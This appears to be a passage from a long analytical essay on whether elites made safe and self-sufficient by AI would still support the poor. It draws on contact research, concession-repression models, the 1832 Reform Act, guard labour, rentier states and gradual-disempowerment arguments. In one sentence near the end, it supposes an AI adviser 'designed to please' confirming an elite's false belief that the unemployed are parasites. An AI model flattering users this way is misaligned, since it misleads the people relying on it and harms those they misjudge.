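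People who felt more threatened were still more prejudiced, but among them, those who had more contact with outgroups were less so. Contact and threat may therefore be largely separate influences on prejudice. This would qualify the plasticity account, because contact could preserve some concern for outsiders when people feel threatened, and a safe elite without contact might still have little concern for them. However, the evidence is correlational and covers many kinds of groups, so we cannot infer from it how a rich person who feared the poor would respond to meeting them.

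### How segregated the rich are

Most Americans have friends from other income groups, but far fewer than chance would produce. A 2022 study by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues analysed the friendships of 72 million American Facebook users. People in the richer half made up about 71 per cent of richer users' friends and about 39 per cent of poorer users' friends. Both figures would be about 50 per cent if people made friends without regard to class. Roughly half of the gap arose because rich and poor people belonged to different schools, neighbourhoods and other groups, and the rest because people tended to befriend those of their own class even within the same group.

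Schools and neighbourhoods separate the very rich even more. An earlier study by Chetty and colleagues found 38 American colleges with more students from the richest 1 per cent of families than from the poorest 60 per cent. The sociologists Kendra Bischoff and Sean Reardon found that the share of families in large metropolitan areas who lived in either affluent or poor neighbourhoods rose from 15 per cent in 1970 to 34 per cent in 2012.

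A 2023 study by Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues used mobile phone locations to estimate how often Americans of different incomes crossed paths. It found that the ten largest metropolitan areas were 67 per cent more segregated by income than places with fewer than 100,000 people. One possible reason is that a large city has restaurants for every budget, while a small town may have only one, where everyone eats. We can learn little from this study about the few thousand richest people, who can travel, live and educate their children almost entirely apart from everyone else.

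### Does distance reduce concern, or do the less concerned keep their distance?

Rich people who live in rich neighborhoods might care less about the poor because they never meet them, or they might have moved to those neighborhoods because they already cared less. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Following people for several years helps, but those who make more friends among the poor may differ in other ways from those who don't.

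The Delhi and Colombian studies are more informative because the rich had little chance to choose whether to have contact with poorer students. Elite schools in Delhi accepted only about one applicant in ten. Fewer than one in twenty of these schools were exempt from the rule requiring them to admit poor students, and applications to the exempt schools did not rise relative to the others. In Colombia, rich students did not start switching to courses with fewer scholarship students. Contact made both groups more favourable to the poor or to redistribution, so it probably causes some of the difference in attitudes between people who have such contact and people who don't.

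But people also choose to keep their distance. Rao used a relay race to measure how much money rich children would give up to avoid a poor teammate, and those who had grown up without poor classmates would give up the most. If they still feel this way as adults, they may pay to live in richer neighbourhoods and send their own children to schools with few poor pupils. Segregation could then persist for generations without anyone intending harm.

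None of these experiments took contact away from people who already had it. Someone who grew up with poor friends might remain concerned about the poor for decades after losing touch with them, but their children would not have had such friends.

### If the rich no longer employed or served other people

Many rich people now meet poorer people mainly as their cleaners, drivers and carers, or as their patients and customers. If machines did the cleaning, driving and caring, and the rich no longer earned their living by serving the public, most of these encounters would end.

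The loss might not increase prejudice much, because contact between employer and employee does not meet Allport's condition of equal status, as Simply Psychology's *Intergroup Contact Hypothesis* points out. White families in apartheid South Africa often employed Black domestic workers to raise their children, yet many of these families supported apartheid. Some of the rich children in Delhi were driven to school by chauffeurs, so they already knew a working adult from another class, but having poor classmates still changed them.

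The loss of work with colleagues may matter more. Lowe describes an experiment in which Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers in an Indian factory to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Mixing improved Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims only on tasks that required continuous coordination. People who worked mainly with AI would need to coordinate this closely with fewer colleagues.

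The rich would also lose a source of information. An employer may learn from a cleaner that rents have doubled or that the local clinic has closed, even if they never become friends. Without such conversations, an AI-empowered elite would know other people mostly through news, statistics and whatever their AI told them. The elite might then misjudge how others live, even though these sources could be more accurate than gossip and available at any time. Londoño-Vélez's students all had access to official poverty figures, but those with few poor classmates still underestimated poverty.

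Schools, places of worship, sport and family ties could still bring people together. Contact could also happen online, where Lowe found larger effects than in person, although nearly all of those experiments involved supporters of rival political parties. But such contact would happen only if the rich chose it or someone required it. For decades, Delhi's elite schools ignored their obligation to admit poor children, and they admitted them in large numbers only after a court prompted the government to enforce it.

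## When elites fear the poor: concession, welfare and repression

Rich people who never meet the poor may still make concessions to them out of fear. On the leverage view, most excluded groups gained their rights because they could riot, strike or refuse to fight, and the powerful offered votes and welfare to stop them. When the British prime minister Earl Grey proposed in 1831 to let more men vote, he told Parliament that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did.

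The plasticity account implies that fear of the poor should have made Grey's class less willing to include them. But that account is mainly about moral concern, while the other account is about what people concede, so the two conflict less than they seem to. An elite may grant rights to people even as it comes to like them less. Buchanan and Powell would call such a concession strategic rather than inclusive.

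### Why an elite would give away power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why rich elites let poor people vote, knowing that they would vote for higher taxes on the rich. They argue that the poor would not have trusted the seemingly cheaper alternative, in which the elite paid off protesters and kept power. Poor people can rarely organise a revolt, and the chance that a depression or a lost war gives them soon passes. The elite then has no reason to keep its promises. The vote is harder to take back, because people form parties and unions that will defend it.

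*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), a later book by Acemoglu and Robinson, adds repression as an option. The elite then chooses the response that prevents a revolution at the least cost to itself.

Suppose that a society has a total income of 100, of which the richest tenth get 50 and everyone else shares the other 50. In a democracy, the majority would tax all income at 50 per cent and divide the proceeds equally. The elite would pay 25 and get 5 back, so it would lose 20 and the poor would gain 20. (The full model also counts the waste that taxes cause.)

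A revolution would destroy 35 per cent of all income and leave the rest to the poor. They would then have 65 instead of 50, so they have a reason to revolt. Democracy would prevent this by giving them 70. The elite could instead keep power and promise to hand over the same extra 20. But if the poor think the elite is as likely to break the promise as to keep it, they would expect to gain only 10, which would leave them with 60, less than the 65 they could get by revolting.

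The elite must therefore extend the vote or use force, and it uses force if that costs less than 20. The table shows how the choice changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Chance that the elite keeps a promise | Cost of repression | Elite's best response | Elite's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable promises, cheap repression | 50% | 10 | Repress | 10 |
| Unreliable promises, expensive repression | 50% | 30 | Extend the vote | 20 |
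| More reliable promises, expensive repression | 80% | 30 | Promise 18.75 | 15 |
| Revolution would destroy 60% of income | Any | Any | Do nothing | 0 |

Repression can also fail. If the repression in the first row fails a quarter of the time, and the elite then loses its remaining 40, its expected loss is 10 + ¼ × 40 = 20. It would lose the same amount under democracy, so an elite with less confidence in its forces would do better to extend the vote.

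Greater inequality makes revolution more attractive to the poor, but it also makes democracy more expensive for the rich. If the richest tenth had 70 instead of 50, the same tax would cost them 30, and they would be willing to spend up to that much on repression.

In the last row, the poor would lose by revolting, so the elite gives them nothing. The elite in this model has no concern for the poor, so people who cannot threaten it keep only what it has no reason to take.

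If the poor can threaten the elite often, the elite may not need to give them the vote, because the repeated threat will force it to keep its promises anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state before it became a democracy. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883, while a law of 1878 still banned socialist organisations. German men could already vote for a national parliament, but the parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote.

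### Did riots win the vote?

Grey's reform provides one of the best tests of this theory. In August 1830, landless farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across much of southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines, and farmers received threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these Swing riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. A general election had been held just before the main wave of riots, and another followed in the spring of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform.

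Each additional riot near a constituency raised reformers' share of its seats by about 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so riots account for about 4.5 points of the total rise from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Other methods gave estimates two to five times as large, which could explain most or all of the rise. The riots did not predict how places had voted in 1830, and riots more than 50 kilometres away had no detectable effect, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they had seen or heard about locally.

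Places that were about to turn to reform might also have been more prone to riots. Aidt and Franck addressed this by using the fact that the riots spread along the roads from the village of Sevenoaks. A place's distance from Sevenoaks by road therefore predicts how many riots it had, but should otherwise have little to do with its politics. But the election was only one of five obstacles the reform had to overcome, and Grey's party had favoured limited reform long before the riots. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the riots, but not in 1832.

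The rioters gained almost nothing, and the government sent troops against them. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men with property, raising the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent. Two years later the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law, meant to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get relief. The Reform Act was a concession to middle-class people who might have led a revolution, and it left the labourers with fewer potential allies. Fear of one group can therefore win rights for another. This fits the plasticity account, since the frightened voters excluded the people they feared.

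Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked for the same effect across Europe between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that a revolution in one country would make elites in neighbouring countries more afraid of their own people. One more revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. For a country with a 10 per cent chance of reform, that would mean about 16 per cent. News of a revolution could also have spread the belief that people deserve a vote. Aidt and Jensen tried to control for this, but its effect is hard to separate from that of fear. For Africa, Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) reports that riots linked to drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

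Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that changing values explain why poor men got the vote. The ideas of Rousseau and Paine were well known in Europe by the early nineteenth century, but reform came at different times in different countries, usually after unrest. They make an exception for British women, who got the vote in two stages after the First World War. Campaigners for women's suffrage had bombed railway stations and cut telegraph wires, but they never threatened revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think that changed attitudes to women mattered more, partly because giving women the vote was unlikely to transfer much money from rich to poor. If they are right, changing values can lead elites to include more people without a threat of revolution, at least when doing so costs the elites little money.

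### When reform fails to calm people

A concession can also make a revolt more likely. In *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson develop Machiavelli's advice that a ruler should either crush opponents or pamper them. If the poor do not know how strong the regime is, they may take a small concession as a sign of weakness and demand more. The elite may therefore prefer either repression or full democracy to anything in between. One of their examples is Louis XVI, who summoned an assembly in 1789 to deal with France's troubles and so invited every village to discuss its grievances.

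Russia's emancipation of the serfs allows a more systematic test. Tsar Alexander II told nobles in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen (2015) compared former serfs with other peasants and found that unrest among the former serfs rose sharply after the reform of 1861. Nobles had considerable control over how the reform was carried out, and many peasants had to pay for land they regarded as theirs. Finkel and his colleagues conclude that the reform raised peasants' hopes and then disappointed them. Fear may therefore lead elites to make reforms that are not generous enough to remove the danger.

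A 2018 study by Paul Castañeda Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger examined the local assemblies that Russia created in 1864. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that a frequent threat makes political rights less necessary, although later spending in those districts did not follow the pattern their theory predicts. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have also had to correct their formal statement of the idea.

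The political scientist Daniel Treisman reviewed democratisations since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and concluded that deliberate concessions can explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered, for example by calling an election they expected to win or starting a war they then lost. This weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's theory more than it weakens the leverage view, since many of these mistakes brought rulers down only because people outside the elite were able to exploit them.

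### When states needed soldiers

Elites may also make concessions because they need people. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined taxes in 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most steeply when they fought wars with mass armies. The top US income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. Giving poorer people the vote had much less effect. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues also found that democracy does not uniformly reduce after-tax inequality.

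Scheve and Stasavage attribute the wartime taxes to an argument about fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while factory owners made money from the war, it seemed only fair to "conscript" wealth too. This explanation combines leverage with moral concern. The argument appealed to a sense of justice, but it became persuasive only when the state needed millions of soldiers, and it lost much of its force when that need ended. In a 2014 paper with Massimiliano Onorato, they argue that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century and that precision weapons later made them less useful. People can therefore lose this kind of leverage when technology changes, even if nobody sets out to take it from them.

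### When elites see poverty as their own problem

The sociologist Abram de Swaan studied why European elites began to support public schools, sewers and welfare. In his account, which he set out in *In Care of the State* (1988), elites act together against poverty when they believe three things:

1. Their own welfare depends on that of the poor.
2. The poor threaten them, for example through crime, revolt or disease.
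3. There is a remedy that would work.

Cholera met all three conditions in the nineteenth century. It could spread from poor districts to rich ones, and engineers could offer sewers and clean water. Fear of infection gave the rich a reason to pay for pipes that served everyone, although Buchanan and Powell expect such fear to make people exclude outsiders. But the rich could also move to cleaner districts, and many did.

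De Swaan also explains why fear of the poor may not be enough to make elites provide relief. If one town fed its beggars, more beggars would come, while neighbouring towns would benefit without paying. Each town therefore preferred to leave relief to the others, and elites needed an organisation, eventually the state, that could make every town contribute.

Later researchers asked whether elites in poorer countries hold similar beliefs. *Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality* (2005), edited by Elisa Reis and Mick Moore, draws on interviews in Bangladesh, Brazil, Haiti, the Philippines and South Africa. Bangladesh's elite tended to sympathize with the poor and had little fear of them, but saw little urgency in helping them beyond education. Brazil's elite worried about crime and regarded poverty as a serious national problem, but thought the state should solve it and did not expect to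 make sacrifices themselves. The interviews suggest that neither sympathy nor fear is enough to make elites act, although people may behave differently from what they tell researchers.

Naomi Hossain, one of the researchers on Bangladesh, later gave fear a larger role. In *The Aid Lab* (2017), she argues that the country's rulers learned from the 1974 famine that they might not survive another one, and that this helps to explain their later efforts to prevent hunger. An elite that seems relaxed about the poor may therefore have already acted to reduce the threat it feared.

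### Guards and prisons

In the nineteenth century, fear of the urban poor could justify both policing them and helping them. Writers often called them the "dangerous classes". Honoré-Antoine Frégier, an official at the Paris police prefecture, published a book in 1840 about these classes and, according to its title, ways to make them better. In *The Dangerous Classes of New York* (1872), the reformer Charles Loring Brace warned that neglected children would grow up to threaten property and order. His charity ran schools and lodging houses, and sent tens of thousands of children to live with farming families, often far from parents who were still alive.

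Political scientists use "securitization" to mean presenting a group or problem as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that if someone declares a threat to the survival of something valuable and the audience accepts this, leaders can break rules they would normally have to follow. For example, a government might call a slum a base for terrorists and then search homes without warrants. Critics object that it is hard to tell when an audience has accepted such a claim, and that police and border officials can treat people as dangerous in their everyday routines, without any dramatic speech.

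Securitization can also bring help. In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council debated AIDS in Africa as a threat to security, which helped attract attention and money. The political scientist Stefan Elbe warned that presenting AIDS this way could put soldiers and elites ahead of the poor people who also needed treatment.

The sociologist Loïc Wacquant argues in *Punishing the Poor* (2009) that the United States increasingly used prisons to manage people whom the new economy had left insecure, while making welfare harder to get. The number of people behind bars rose from about 380,000 in 1975 to about two million in 2000. In support of this argument, the sociologists Katherine Beckett and Bruce Western found that states with less generous welfare tended to imprison more people. But violent crime had also risen sharply since the early 1960s, and many residents of poor neighbourhoods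 wanted more policing. Spending on some programmes for the poor, such as medical care and tax credits for low-paid workers, also grew during these decades. Wacquant explains who went to prison more convincingly than why governments built so many prisons.

The economists Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles tried to measure "guard labour", the work of keeping other people in line. In a 2014 article, they counted police, soldiers, prison officers, private guards and similar workers, and reported that their share of the American labour force had risen fivefold since 1890. There were more than a million private guards, about as many as high-school teachers. Unequal states such as New York and Louisiana employed about twice as many security workers, relative to their labour force, as more equal states such as Idaho and New Hampshire. In a 2006 paper, Jayadev and Bowles used a much broader definition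 that included workplace supervisors, and found that guard labour made up roughly a quarter of the labour force.

Those figures depend heavily on who is counted. Supervisors also train and coordinate people, and the size of an army depends mostly on foreign policy. Whatever its level of inequality, New York may need more guards because it has a huge city full of valuable property. Still, the figures show that a rich democracy can pay for a great deal of protection without reducing inequality, and that this protection has required many people, most of them far from rich.

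### What tips the balance

Rulers have needed many people to carry out repression, so how hard it is depends partly on whether those people obey. In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. That December the Romanian army changed sides, and the regime fell within days. Rulers who depend on conscripts or badly paid police must keep at least those people content, but they would not have to keep machines content.

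Whether elites choose repression also depends on the source of their wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson expect landowners to favour repression more than industrialists do. Land is easier to tax than machinery or skills, so landowners have more to lose from democracy, and fighting does less damage to a field than to a factory whose workers have to cooperate. Consistent with this, many revolutions, including those in Russia, Mexico and China, took place in mainly agricultural countries, where elites had refused to compromise until it was too late.

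Democracy costs the elite something every year, but in Aidt and Jensen's model repression has a cost only when the elite uses it. If democracy would cost 2 a year and the elite values each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, democracy's total cost is 2 / 0.05 = 40. Crushing one uprising is therefore cheaper than democracy if it costs less than 40. An elite that expected many uprisings would have to add up the cost of crushing all of them.

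The excluded can also make concessions less risky for elites. During South Africa's transition from apartheid, the African National Congress accepted constitutional limits on what a majority could do, which reassured the white minority that democracy would not ruin them. Such a deal requires an organisation that can bargain for the excluded and keep its side of the agreement.

Governments often combine concession and repression. Bismarck insured workers while banning their political organisations, and Grey's government gave votes to shopkeepers while prosecuting labourers. An elite that can divide its opponents this way only has to satisfy some of them.

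### Does a concession become a conviction?

Some leaders act from both fear and concern. Alfonso López Pumarejo, the Colombian president who introduced universal male suffrage in 1936, thought neglecting the poor was both wrong and dangerous. In such cases, nobody can tell from the reform alone how much each motive contributed.

A forced concession might also produce real concern later. In the 1860s, leading British Conservatives openly opposed giving workers the vote, and hardly anyone in British public life would do so today. This may partly reflect a change of conviction, but workers' leverage may still explain much of it, because they have never lost the vote and any politician who wanted to take it away would have to face them at an election.

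The American South is more informative because the leverage did disappear. After the Civil War, Congress and the army forced Southern states to let Black men vote. Federal protection weakened after 1877, and white politicians used violence, fraud and new laws to reverse the concession. In Louisiana, thirty years of Black voting had not persuaded the state's white leaders that Black men were entitled to vote. The number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, after the state adopted a new constitution.

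Institutions can change attitudes, however. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, after some 40 years of communism, East Germans still favoured a larger role for the state in providing for people than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. But many East Germans had also benefited from the communist system, so their views may reflect what they were used to receiving more than concern for others.

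Whether people feel they chose a change may also matter. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) studied attitudes to gay people in the United States as same-sex marriage became legal. Prejudice was already falling, and it fell faster in states after they legalised same-sex marriage themselves. In states where the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling imposed it, prejudice rose afterwards. The states that acted first were probably more tolerant to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. But if people commonly resent imposed changes, the concessions they make out of fear are among the least likely to become convictions.

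## Would the conditions hold between AI-empowered elites and superfluous populations?

Suppose that AI made a small elite safe from everyone else and able to do without their labour. On Buchanan and Powell's theory, the safety should make it easier for the elite to care about other people. But someone could also accept that theory and argue that the elite would abandon them:

1. A small elite will control AI that does nearly all work, including the work of police and soldiers.
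2. The elite will then neither need nor fear anyone else, so it will have no self-interested reason to support them.
3. It will regard everyone else as outsiders.
4. Safety allows people to care about outsiders but does not make them care.
5. What makes them care is the benefit of cooperating with outsiders, which the elite will have lost.
6. So the elite will stop supporting other people, and many of them will lose the means to live.

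Buchanan and Powell accept that safety is not enough to produce concern for outsiders, and the fall in foreign aid after the Cold War supports them. They do not accept the interdependence view, which holds that such concern comes only from the benefits of cooperation. That view is too strong, since people in rich countries already spend some money on strangers who can do nothing for them. Members of the elite may have such concern before they take control, and the argument gives no reason why they would lose it.

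An elite could also stop supporting people without taking anything from them. Farmers, cooks and nurses it did not need could keep working for one another, as most people do now. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, accepts a similar point about AI systems that no longer need humans, but adds that people can become worse off without being attacked if a stronger party outbids them for land, energy and materials. The paper is a game-theoretic model of relations between humans and AI, but it also applies to an elite, because Mohseni treats the people who control AI as the other party if AI remains a tool.

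### Would the elite need anyone?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI is better than they are at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, since every hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks people's care for other people will give humans a lasting advantage over AI.

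Mohseni replies to Smith that workers benefit an elite only if they produce more than the resources they live on are worth. If a worker produces $5 worth of output a day, but the land and energy that keep her alive would earn $20 if AI used them, the elite gains by giving those resources to AI. Smith concedes an exception of this kind.

Even people who do essential work may have little bargaining power. If the elite needed a thousand technicians and a million people could do the job, those people would have to undercut one another. In Mohseni's model, people keep their leverage only if they control something that AI cannot get elsewhere. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan that run essential parts of the chip supply chain. These countries would therefore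 have substantial bargaining power in the early stages of very rapid AI progress. But their governments and companies would hold that power, and ordinary Dutch or Taiwanese people would benefit only if those in charge shared the gains.

### Would the elite see its compatriots as outsiders?

Most research on threat and prejudice concerns ordinary people's attitudes to minorities, such as immigrants. In the AI scenario, a few rulers would decide how to treat a majority that includes their compatriots, old classmates and cousins. An executive in San Francisco may see an unemployed welder in Ohio as a fellow American or as a member of another class, and we can't tell from this research which would matter more to her.

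Rulers' attitudes also have much larger effects than those of voters, who each cast one vote. A ruler who slightly prefers his or her own group can decide whether millions of people eat. Rulers may differ from most survey respondents too, since some people gain power partly because they are unusually ambitious.

The closest evidence comes from studies of rich schoolchildren and students at an elite university, and from interviews with elites in poorer countries. All of these people depended on others, and none could have ruled alone. We therefore have to infer how a much more secure elite would behave, and we could be wrong in either direction.

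The elite is most likely to see foreigners as outsiders. In *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that the leading AI companies are concentrated in a few rich countries and China. Most of the people who might become superfluous live elsewhere. An American or Chinese elite could therefore support its compatriots generously and still give almost nothing to most of the people in need.

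### How AI would change the conditions for inclusion

AI would probably make most goods much cheaper, which should favour inclusion on the plasticity account. But land, energy, raw materials and high status would still be scarce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one possible future in which people live comfortably but lose their influence over the economy, and another in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich society.

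AI could eventually make the elite physically secure by watching for unrest and replacing human guards. Before then, it might help a few angry people do more damage than they could without it, so the elite might feel less safe for some years. Even a secure elite could react to false alarms, since it would lose nothing by shutting out people it did not need.

The gains from cooperation would mostly disappear. People might still want human company, care or performances, but probably not enough to employ everyone. Rich and poor people would also lose much of their contact at work.

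AI could make the elite's beliefs about other people either more or less accurate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to select and interpret more and more of what people read. Forethought compares AI advisers to the people around a president, who may be cronies or honest enough to disagree. A member of the elite who heard that the unemployed were dangerous parasites could ask an AI to check the claim, but an AI designed to please might confirm it. The elite would probably choose its own AI advisers, so its beliefs would depend partly on how much disagreement it wanted to hear.

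### When people are neither dangerous nor useful

The four views predict different responses to each combination of threat and usefulness:

| How other people seem to the elite | Adaptive plasticity | Fixed limits | Interdependence | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threat, high usefulness | Concern narrows, though the elite may still bargain | Hostility, with cooperation only where institutions enforce it | Concern can survive while both sides gain | Concessions, or repression that keeps people working |
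| High threat, low usefulness | Exclusion, perhaps violence | Exclusion, perhaps violence | Little concern and no gains to restrain hostility | Concessions or repression, whichever costs less |
| Low threat, high usefulness | Concern can grow | Tolerance, but favouritism towards the elite's own members | Concern grows | Enough pay to keep people working |
| Low threat, low usefulness | Concern can survive if culture and moral reasoning support it | Neglect, because few care enough to pay | Concern fades as habits of cooperation die out | Nothing, except by accident |

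When people are useful or dangerous, self-interest explains much of how the elite treats them. The elite has to keep useful people alive and working, and pay off or repress dangerous ones. The views disagree here about the elite's motives and sometimes about its methods. When people are neither useful nor dangerous, self-interest gives the elite almost no reason to help them, so their treatment depends on whether the elite cares about them. The views disagree about whether it does, so their predictions range from lasting support to complete neglect.

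### The concession model with AI

One can also change the numbers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of concession and repression. In the earlier example, the richest tenth had a combined income of 50, and so did everyone else. Suppose that AI raises total income from 100 to 1,000, and the elite gets 990. Everyone else earns no wages and shares the remaining 10, which comes from land and savings.

Machine guards cost 5 and leave a revolt with a 1 per cent chance of success. A successful revolt would still destroy 35 per cent of all income, which would leave the rebels with 650. If they failed, they would lose everything, so a revolt would give them an average of 0.01 × 650 = 6.5.

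| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elite's income | 50 | 990 |
| Everyone else's income | 50 | 10 |
| Their expected income from a revolt | 65 | 6.5 |
| Elite's loss under democracy | 20 | 445 |
| Cost of repression | 10 to 30 | 5 |

People would now lose by revolting, so an elite that cared only about itself would concede nothing. It could take another 3.5 from them before a revolt became worthwhile. Democracy would cost the elite 445, because a 50 per cent tax on all income would take 495 from it and return only 50. Even if one revolt in ten succeeded, the elite would expect to lose only about 100 by letting people revolt, so it would still refuse to share power.

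A little concern changes this result. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income gives them the same benefit. Let *w* be the weight that members of the elite give to another person's satisfaction relative to their own. There are nine other people for each member of the elite, so the elite prefers a division in which

everyone else's total income / elite's total income = 9 × *w*.

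The elite needs a *w* of 50 / (9 × 950), or about 0.006, to give everyone else their old income of 50 and keep 950. Before AI, it would have needed a *w* of 50 / (9 × 50), or about 0.11, to leave them the same amount. The required concern falls by about 95 per cent. The transfer of 40 takes 4 per cent of the elite's income. But if *w* is zero, the elite gives nothing, however rich it becomes.

### States that no longer need their people

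Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or going on strike, but more because these institutions have always needed human labour. A government needs taxpayers to fund it and officials to carry out its decisions. It also draws its police and soldiers from the population, so harming that population too much risks disobedience or a coup. AI could remove each of these needs without anyone planning to disempower the public.

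A government's tax base could shrink quickly. In a model by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that Irwin and colleagues use, the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income, is

*L* / (1 + *ε* × *L*),

where *L* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, this maximum falls from about 46 per cent of national income when *L* is 60 per cent to about 9.5 per cent when *L* is 10 per cent. The government would then depend mainly on the owners of AI for its revenue.

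Some writers call the wider problem the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse, in which oil wealth can harm a country's people. They argue that competition between states has rewarded investment in people since the industrial revolution, because a strong state needed educated workers and inventors and gained by finding talent in every class. If AI can do the work, a state that spends on schools could fall behind one that spends on data centres. Feudal lords exploited their peasants but needed them alive, whereas a state with enough AI might not need its people alive.

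Redistribution would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make people more vulnerable. They would rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them. A government that paid everyone's living expenses could threaten to stop paying anyone who protested.

These arguments explain how incentives would change, but governments do not always follow incentives. Rentier states, which live mainly on payments for a resource such as oil, provide some evidence of how governments behave. Irwin and colleagues write that states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have lost the incentive to look after their people, and that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are much better off and get free health care and schooling. Kulveit and colleagues claim more cautiously that oil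 money makes a state less dependent on its citizens and helps it buy the loyalty of important groups.

Resource-rich countries have fared very differently. Equatorial Guinea's rulers became very rich from oil while most of the population remained poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana used diamond revenue to build schools and roads, and has held regular elections since independence. Researchers disagree about the average political effect of resource wealth. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, while Michael Ross found that oil has helped autocracies survive since about 1980.

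The Gulf states are the most informative case for a superfluous population. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants do most of the work and citizens are about a tenth of the population. The state gives its citizens well-paid public jobs and generous benefits, while migrants have few political rights and little chance of citizenship. Belonging to the nation therefore seems to matter more than being useful to it, which is encouraging for an elite's compatriots but not for foreigners.

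Gulf rulers may also be generous because they are afraid. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending, much of it on housing and jobs. Rulers there still rely on human soldiers and officials, most of whom have families among the citizens. An AI-empowered elite might not need human soldiers and officials.

### Does plenty make generosity nearly free?

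Optimists can point out that AI might make it very cheap to support everyone. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in people's hands, they need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. Mohseni agrees that growth means fewer resources are needed to satisfy people, but replies that it gives nobody a reason to provide them.

How much concern the elite would need also depends on what else it could do with the resources. In Mohseni's model, the controllers' concern, *α*, runs from 0, which means that they care only about their own goal, to 1, which means that they care only about other people. If they have nearly all the bargaining power and do not need other people, then to leave those people as well off as before AI they need an *α* of

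*κ* / (*κ* + *s*/*e*),

where *κ* is how much of their goal they achieve per unit of resources, *s* is how productive resources are in other people's hands and *e* is about 2.72.

| *κ* | *s* | Concern needed (*α*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.96 |

The exact figures depend on the units, but comparing the rows is still useful. If *κ* and *s* grow equally fast, the elite needs no more concern than before, but if AI improves the elite's own uses of resources faster, the elite needs much more concern.

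This seems to contradict the altered concession model, in which growth greatly reduced the concern that the elite needed. Growth had that effect there because the elite valued each extra unit of income less as it grew richer. If an extra unit were always worth as much to the elite as when its income was 50, the required *w* would stay at about 0.11, however rich the elite became.

The case for optimism therefore depends on whether the elite would ever have enough. Someone who wants houses, travel and good health will eventually run out of things to buy, but someone who wants the most powerful AI or the largest share of the solar system may not. Forethought makes a related argument for sharing power, that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. Both options yield the same amount of pie on average, so the guaranteed share is better only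 for someone who gains less from each extra slice than from the one before. Most people probably do, but ambitious rulers might not.

Existing norms could also protect people, because an elite would start with today's laws, habits and friendships. The tolerance in India's old trading ports lasted for centuries after the original trade ended. Forethought suggests strengthening institutions in advance, for example by designing AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and by requiring armed forces to get their AI from several companies.

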